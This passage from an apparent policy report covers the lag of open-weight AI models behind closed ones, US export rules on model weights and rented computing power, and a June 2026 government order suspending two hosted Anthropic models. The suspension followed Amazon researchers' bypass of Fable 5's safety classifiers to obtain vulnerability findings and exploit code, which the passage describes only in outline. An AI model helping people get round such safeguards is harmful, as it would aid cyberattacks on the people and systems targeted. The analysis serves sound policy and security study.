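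The Decoder's explanation also doesn't easily account for GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, that model built attacks about as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders, so Z.ai would have had little opportunity to distil it. Z.ai may have distilled other models or developed the skill itself. Either way, restricting access to the strongest teacher model didn't preserve Anthropic's lead in this skill for long.

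### Delaying an imitation

A student model no longer needs the service once it has been trained, so control over the service can at most delay an imitation. Identity checks and account closures can do so without shutting out honest customers, whereas suspending the service would shut them out too. However, the fraudulent accounts show that such checks can fail for a while.

In the worked example, the model of a distiller that needed the service every day would appear 18 days late, on day 138 instead of day 120. A permanent suspension from day 3 could delay it much longer, because the distiller would have to find another teacher or work out the missing skills alone. If so, 117 days would underestimate what the state gained. But a distiller can replace its teacher quickly when several companies offer models of similar ability. A laboratory that never used the service would not be delayed. No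 measurements so far show which case is typical.

The best hint of an effect dates from late 2026. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was having difficulty with such defences. One defence obscures the model's reasoning, which leaves a distiller with less to learn from. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow from three to six months to as long as nine months, but doesn't show how it reached that figure.

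Even if the lag did grow, it would be hard to show that the defences caused it. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases in the same period because it had less access to advanced chips. Artificial Analysis had also changed its index, which moved Chinese models slightly further down. A convincing test would compare one laboratory's progress with and without access to a teacher model, using the same computing power, but a laboratory accused of distillation has little reason to supply the data.

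### Signs of a wider or narrower lag

The two lags have moved in opposite directions so far. AISI put the cyber lag at six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, and at four to seven months in mid-2026. Epoch put the overall lag at three months (about 7 ECI points) in October 2025 and four months (8 points) in May 2026. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

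Measuring the gap in days and in index points can also lead to different conclusions. K3.1 Pro was fewer days behind at release than K3 had been, which suggests the gap is narrowing. But by late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro scored 47. When closed models improve quickly, the same lag in days means a larger difference in ability, so a state that fears what the newest model can do should probably track both measures.

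The clearest sign of whether the lag is changing would come from one evaluator running the same private tests on every major open release. For cyber, the evaluator could record when an open-weight model first completes the simulated company attack six times in ten, or gains full control on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The lag is shrinking if open models match closed models on these results sooner than they did on earlier ones. If months pass without a match, the lag is already growing, though its final length is still unknown.

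If defences against distillation were lengthening the lag, it should grow most for skills whose outputs developers guard closely, and less for skills that a laboratory can train by checking answers automatically, as in mathematics. A chip shortage would more likely slow progress in all these skills.

US export rules don't keep American open-weight developers from buying the best chips. Yet Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag. Good access to chips evidently doesn't guarantee a short lag, though Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than its rivals spent on their closed models.

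## US export rules for weights and for computing power

American export law treats a model file, a hosted service and a rented machine differently. Sending someone the file can be an export, but letting them use a model or a computer over a network was long thought not to be an export, provided they received no controlled code or technology. Since November 2026, a rule has restricted some rentals of computing power by regulating the chips that supply it.

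### Items, exports and published files

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "items", meaning commodities (such as chips), software and technology. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use another item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026). Weights fit these categories awkwardly, since they are neither a program in the usual sense nor instructions for making something. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, long before today's AI.

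BIS assigns an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) to each type of item it specifically controls. The ECCN helps determine where the item can go without a licence. Everything else is classed as EAR99 and needs a licence mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain military or weapons uses.

A company exports software when it sends the code abroad or makes it available for download there, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting a foreign person inspect source code inside the United States is a release, which can count as a deemed export. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so on an ordinary reading of the rules the provider has not released them. The model's answers could still contain controlled technology, as the Law Reform Institute's tests suggested.

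Most published software and technology is outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, publishing means making something available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, for example by posting it on a public website. A developer can therefore usually post weights publicly without an export licence, even if it would need one to send the same unpublished file to a single customer. The exclusion protects open science, and licensing one recipient of a file that everyone else can download would achieve little, though the result looks odd as a security policy. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an unsigned policy analysis, cautions that the exclusion depends on how an item is classified and released. Terms of use that forbid passing the weights on might put it in doubt.

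BIS can also narrow the exclusion. Files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun remain under the EAR even if someone has posted them online. A similar exception for weights could stop an American developer from publishing a new model, though it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

### The cloud opinions

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). It gave this view in an advisory opinion, which answers a company's question about the regulations but is not itself a regulation. The reasoning depends on what the customer receives. Someone abroad who rents a supercomputer in Virginia receives the results of a calculation, but the computer stays there.

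In a 2011 opinion, BIS advised that a cloud company generally needed no deemed-export licence for foreign employees who maintain its systems, because the company was not the exporter of its customers' data. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. According to Legal 500, it also took the view that hosting software for foreign users was not an export if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website in the summer of 2026, according to Mondaq.

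Under the opinions, a foreign customer could use a closed American model through an API, and a foreign company that already had a model's weights could run them on rented American chips. A Chinese company with a copy of Kimi K3, for example, would have needed a licence to buy the best Nvidia accelerators but apparently not to rent them in Singapore. The government could restrict either activity only by changing or reinterpreting the rules. It reinterpreted them in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two hosted models, but that order applied only to Anthropic.

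### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control weights as a class in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set security standards for data centres holding closed weights abroad. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) describes the new control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The category, ECCN 4E091, applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

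An exporter needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would refuse by default, except for 18 friendly countries and territories such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The rule also covered weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, so a company couldn't avoid it just by training the model in another country.

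According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the official aim was to have advanced weights stored under strict security when they left the United States. That aim makes sense only for weights that are still secret. BIS left out published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computing power, and because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. Both reasons could have stopped being true as open models improved. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since keeping them secret would deny little to people who could already get a better one.

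The rule did not restrict ordinary API access or hosted inference, according to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*. Wiley Rein reports that BIS wanted to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign users access to the best American ones. Hosting serves both purposes because the developer keeps the weights.

The 10^26 threshold could have missed some capable models. A common estimate of training compute is:

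FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training a closed model of the same design would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, on 15.5 trillion. Unless Moonshot used far more data for K3, or a great deal of computing in later stages of training, a closed K3 could have been exported without a 4E091 licence. As training methods became more efficient, more models would have avoided the licence requirement each year.

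### From non-enforcement to rescission

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. This didn't remove the rule from the regulations, although some accounts, including National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), date its rescission to that announcement. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed parts of the rule on 26 August 2026, such as a limit on how much computing power an approved company could install outside certain countries.

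The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS never enforced the category during the 22 months it was in the regulations.

The EAR no longer have a category specifically for model weights. A developer sending closed weights to a foreign data centre presumably has to treat them as EAR99 or fit them into a category written for something else. BIS can still require a licence from an individual company through an is-informed letter. A licence requirement would not have stopped thieves, but the rescission also removed security conditions that would have made weights harder to steal from some foreign data centres.

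### The Remote Access Security Act

The US began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS barred exporters from sending the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of AI chips, although some of those chips were probably then smuggled into China.

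The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), introduced in April 2025, would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The official summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction. Because this definition isn't limited to chips, it might also cover a hosted model if BIS classified the model as a controlled item.

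The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' page on the bill, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by 18 November, WilmerHale reports. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Similar restrictions may become law sooner through the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 4 December. The bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act as well as the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban chip sales for at least 18 months and has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to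 China and remote access to them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted before Congress did, with the same interim rule that ended the Diffusion Rule, and is accepting public comments on it until 19 January 2027. The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that these items are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia and Iran. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

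Knowledge here includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, and BIS expects suppliers to investigate. A chip seller has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

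A data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing power to covered companies after the chips are delivered, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

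BIS can restrict rentals by regulating the chips, without declaring that a rental is itself an export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that a working group of experts considered limits on overseas data centres "quite doable", because the government can attach conditions to the export of the hardware. WilmerHale is less sure that BIS has the authority. It says the rule appears to regulate a service as well as an item, and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed new powers. A court could therefore uphold the limits on shipping chips but reject some of the duties on foreign companies that only rent them out.

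### What counts as significant

The rule doesn't separately define "significant" computing power, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) ties the term to the rule's limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its maximum speed:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

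A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). National Law Review used such figures to estimate how many chips exceed the limit. The last column below shows how many separate copies of K3 would fit under that limit, using the smallest setups that can run the model.

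| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Copies of K3 that fit under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 23 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 47 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 20 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 27 |

The H200 can hold more copies of a large model than the H100 because it has more memory, although both chips do arithmetic at the same speed. The export limit is based on arithmetic speed, so it is a poor guide to how many copies someone can hold.

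BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies receive at one data centre, or across linked data centres that share work and resources as a single system. An operator whose existing Chinese customers bring it close to the limit might therefore turn away even a small new one rather than apply for a licence.

A separate control can apply below the limit. BIS now says that its 2023 rule has always required a licence when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company that rents most of a small facility could meet this test with far less than 12 million TPP. BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with years of advice that renting out computing power was outside the EAR.

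### Training and inference

BIS wants to stop covered companies from using rented chips to train advanced models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the limit applies to computing power regardless of its use, so a data centre that provides 800 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence whether the company is training a new model or answering questions with K3. The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify.

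Training matters more when the customer comes from a country that the rule doesn't list. Greenberg Traurig explains that a data centre can still need a licence if that customer trains models for a covered company, helps it train them or supplies models to it. For example, if an Indian company rented chips to train a model for a Chinese client, the data centre could need a licence. It is less clear whether "supplying" a model includes answering a Chinese client's requests through an API without handing over the weights.

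The limit restricts training much more than inference. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run that used 40% of that, a realistic share, would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same computing power could run K3 on 27 servers with eight B300s each. If each server held about 70 contexts of 100,000 tokens, as AMD estimates for a server with similar memory, the 27 servers could support nearly 1,900 agents at once. Further training of an existing model, including training that removes safeguards, also fits easily under the limit.

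This rule is therefore likely to be more useful to a state that wants to slow the development of rival models than to one that fears the misuse of existing copies.

### Running a copy on rented machines

The rule selects customers by where their company is based, so it doesn't cover most people who might rent machines to run a dangerous model. A criminal group in a country that isn't on the list can rent an eight-accelerator server without triggering the rule. So can a small Chinese company, as long as its data centre stays under the limit and it isn't the main user. Neither the chip seller nor the data centre operator has to ask which model a customer is running.

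A larger Chinese company might divide its work among several providers. Tang and Tran warn that customers can evade such limits by splitting work across many small rentals. Some of their experts thought that if a job could be split across ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower. Splitting is easier for inference than for training, because each copy of a model can answer requests on its own, whereas the machines in a large training run must exchange results constantly. The provision on linked data centres covers sites that work as one system, so it may not cover independent copies at unrelated companies.

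Cloud companies would have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across many accounts to catch such customers. Tang and Tran point out that this would mostly affect lawful users such as researchers and startups. A lower limit would also subject more of these users to checks.

The rule has a larger gap inside the United States. According to National Law Review, it doesn't cover computing power rented from an American data centre, because the chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, though other laws might still stop it. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS clearer authority over such rentals. A more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud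 bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The government can also act against a particular company. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Exports to companies on this list generally need a licence. A listing can make it hard for a data centre to get more chips, but it doesn't switch off those it already has.

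### Machines already owned

Export rules affect owners of computing hardware mainly when they buy it. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A group in Malaysia may therefore find it harder than a group in France to buy its own server for K3.

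In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them. By 11 May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. That limits who else may use the chips but doesn't prevent the buyer from running a downloaded model on them.

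Someone who lawfully owns a server and runs a published model on it for their own use exports nothing, so these rules give BIS no grounds to intervene. But the EAR prohibit using an item that the user knows was exported illegally, so an owner may not use chips they know were smuggled. That prohibition matters to a company with American customers or suppliers, but it is unlikely to worry an intelligence service or a company in China that does no business with the United States.

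### Chips from outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, a chip designed and made outside the United States can be subject to the EAR if its production used American technology or equipment. BIS kept this rule when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies anywhere risked breaking the law by using certain Huawei Ascend chips, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology without permission. The warning may deter a cloud company in Malaysia or Europe, but the United States has little means of enforcing it inside China.

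The November rule is meant to limit the supply instead. It gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip is outside the controls, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Chinese factories can still produce chips at home, but far fewer than China's largest AI companies want. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy could allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

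A shortage on that scale can hold back companies that train new models or serve millions of people. But a few dozen chips are enough to run a private copy of a large model, and a government or well-connected company could probably get them from domestic production. Tang and Tran also expect tighter cloud rules to push some customers towards buying hardware, smuggling it or renting from non-American providers. Customers who switch to their own Chinese chips would no longer depend on any company that American regulators can easily reach.

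## The US order of June 2026 against two hosted models

Five months before the remote access rule, the Commerce Department tried to control access to AI models directly, through an order against Anthropic. The order is the clearest test so far of a state suspending a hosted model. It took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, and the government withdrew it before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

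### The dispute over a bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because Fable 5 was for the general public, Anthropic added strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small group of organisations that would use it for defence. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

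Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of those safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) mentions reports that the government gave the company 90 minutes to act.

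The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same abilities. Officials had just learned of one bypass and couldn't be sure how far others might extend it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

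Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It believes that no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass, and that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow bypass would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear standards and a fair process.

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In the separate litigation that followed, a divided appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge, but it doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

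### From the letter to the shutdown

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. The order, an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to a "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

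A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. That would include a Canadian visiting California and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The order didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time and faced penalties for mistakes, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It left its other models running.

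Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the two sides stayed in contact almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

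The second letter didn't exempt Fable 5. So for a few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still couldn't use Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if the government trusted those organisations more than the safeguards.

On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also notes this request. It is evidence that the administration's worries extended beyond Anthropic's models, although the government made a request to OpenAI before launch and issued an order to Anthropic after launch.

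Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to add more of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce".

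### The terms of the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the reported bypass. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that researchers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When this happens, Fable 5 users see a notice and their request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

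Anthropic made four further commitments:

- It will give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards as well.
- When it finds a serious bypass or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
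- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic describes these measures partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation and partly as its own proposals, so it isn't clear which of them the government demanded in exchange for lifting the order. None gives the government a formal veto over the next release, but a company whose best models became unavailable in one evening may find it hard to refuse a request to delay it.

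The company also began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they might still have disagreed about the scores, but they would have been arguing about the same questions.

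William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, doubts that better safeguards can settle such disputes for long, because there is never a permanent, foolproof fix, as he writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Anthropic largely agrees. It expects people to find more bypasses and has set up a programme for researchers to report them.

### Two legal authorities

The first of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law that authorizes the EAR. It lets the government set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

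The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. According to the Mondaq article, the public record gives this concern some factual basis, because the models reportedly had offensive abilities. But the provision is an odd basis for an order that also stops a Canadian lawyer from using Fable 5. The article finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

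The order seems to have restricted access by nationality because of the law it used rather than the danger the models posed. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, points out that it would have allowed an American cybercriminal to keep using Fable 5 while excluding a French expert defending a hospital. He thinks the administration wanted the models offline for everyone and chose export law because it was the quickest tool available. He found no other law that clearly allowed the government to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop.

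If Christakis is right, the government had no clear power to order a domestic shutdown and got one only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that verified every user's nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. Better identity checks would therefore make such an order less disruptive, but also less effective against dangerous users who are American.

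### Is access to a model an export?

Neither provision settles whether using a hosted model involves an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with the file | Ordinary users never receive the file |
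| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter named no particular outputs |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS had long treated remote access as outside the EAR |

Export law fits the weights best, but a control on the weights alone wouldn't have required Anthropic to close its service. It might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The second theory could justify blocking particular answers, but the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers to justify a complete ban on foreign users, and that was the point in dispute.

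Lutnick's letter relied on the broadest theory. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this theory is hard to defend for foreign nationals inside the United States. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that seeing an item briefly or having only potential access to it may not be enough. A Fable user sees only the model's answers.

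According to the essay, the government will probably reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release. The essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

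The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is imperfect, because reverse engineering aims to recover the original program and distillation produces only an imitation. That difference helps Anthropic on the legal question, but it is less reassuring for security, since a good imitation may be all a rival needs.

Two other arguments against the order seem weaker. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could use the exclusion for published software, but letting millions of people query a model doesn't publish its weights, just as answering searches doesn't publish a search engine's code. The model's answers might also count as "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects, but Lutnick didn't rely on the emergency powers act that contains this protection.

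On balance, the order's critics have the better legal argument, particularly given BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing and the House's passage of a separate bill on remote access. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the framework "facially plausible", and courts often hesitate to overrule the government on national security. BIS could give a future order a stronger legal basis by publishing a control with technical thresholds for all developers. Mondaq suggests using a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521. Companies would then know in advance which models worry the government, but BIS would still have to explain why access is an export.

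### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and was building Fable 5 into its product. It also employs developers in Canada.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other laws. According to TechRadar's *Way out of line*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It blamed the government for the shutdown rather than Anthropic, because Anthropic had acted under threat of penalties. The question of blame mattered because the letter didn't mention Legion's American staff, who had also lost access to the model.

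The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to block its enforcement.

The government lifted the controls a week later. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore set no precedent on whether access to a model is an export. It also shows that a short suspension is hard to challenge, because the government can cause the damage and withdraw the order before a judge considers the merits.

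### Why the order worked so quickly

The order took effect within hours because nobody outside Anthropic's control was known to have a copy of the weights. Lutnick had to write to only one company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access through their cloud services, but this didn't weaken the order because they depended on Anthropic for the models and were subject to American law.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them by the evening of 12 June. Shutting down Anthropic's service would then have removed only one source of the model. An is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it, so Commerce would have had to write to each American host separately.

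The legal basis would have been weaker too. Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, and most published software is not. BIS might have tried to control the file under its interim power in ECRA instead, but copies would already have been on computers around the world.

Publishing the weights would also have made the dispute over the bypass almost irrelevant, since private copies would have run without Anthropic's classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so publishing the weights of the public version would have given everyone the basis of the restricted one and made a list of trusted partners pointless.

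Lutnick feared that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models. Those agencies are also among the more likely thieves, so even one stolen copy could have defeated the order's stated purpose.

The government may not have needed a shutdown to get the new classifier, since Anthropic could have added it while the service was running. But according to Sacks, the company had refused to fix the problem when asked, and losing its two best models gave it a strong reason to cooperate. The government had that leverage only because it could let the service resume. If the weights had been public, the government would have had much less to offer.

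### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main factual claim was that other models could already do what Amazon had reported. On 12 June it mentioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example. In later tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

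These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result, but there is some outside support. R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said Amazon's team was asking questions that "normal defenders would ask". Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

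The claim is persuasive about the results in Amazon's report. If it is right, the order didn't even remove those abilities from Anthropic's customers, because Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights, and if it did so for K2.7, no order to any provider could have withdrawn those abilities.

But the claim doesn't extend to everything the model can do. Anthropic can't argue both that Mythos 5 is the best model in the world at exploiting vulnerabilities and that suspending it takes nothing from an attacker. Anthropic answers that the bypass gave access to only a small part of the model's abilities, in an area the classifiers blocked just as a precaution. Amazon's report supports that, since weaker models could do everything in it. But the report doesn't rule out that the same technique could have gone further with more work.

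Hoefer describes two ways to decide such cases. A government can ask whether a model adds to what adversaries can already do, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The first approach favours Anthropic. The second is easier to apply, but it could justify restricting almost every advanced model, since nearly all have some sensitive ability.

Hoefer thinks the second approach deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. This argument is strong for weights but weaker for hosted models, because officials who wait a week for better evidence can still switch a hosted model off. The risk of waiting is that someone might carry out an attack or collect outputs in the meantime. The evidence in June probably justified urgent testing and a quick repair more clearly than an immediate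 shutdown.

The shutdown also harmed security. IAPP quotes a letter in which cybersecurity experts complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had chosen because they protect important systems, lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers who used other models were unaffected.

### Allies and customers

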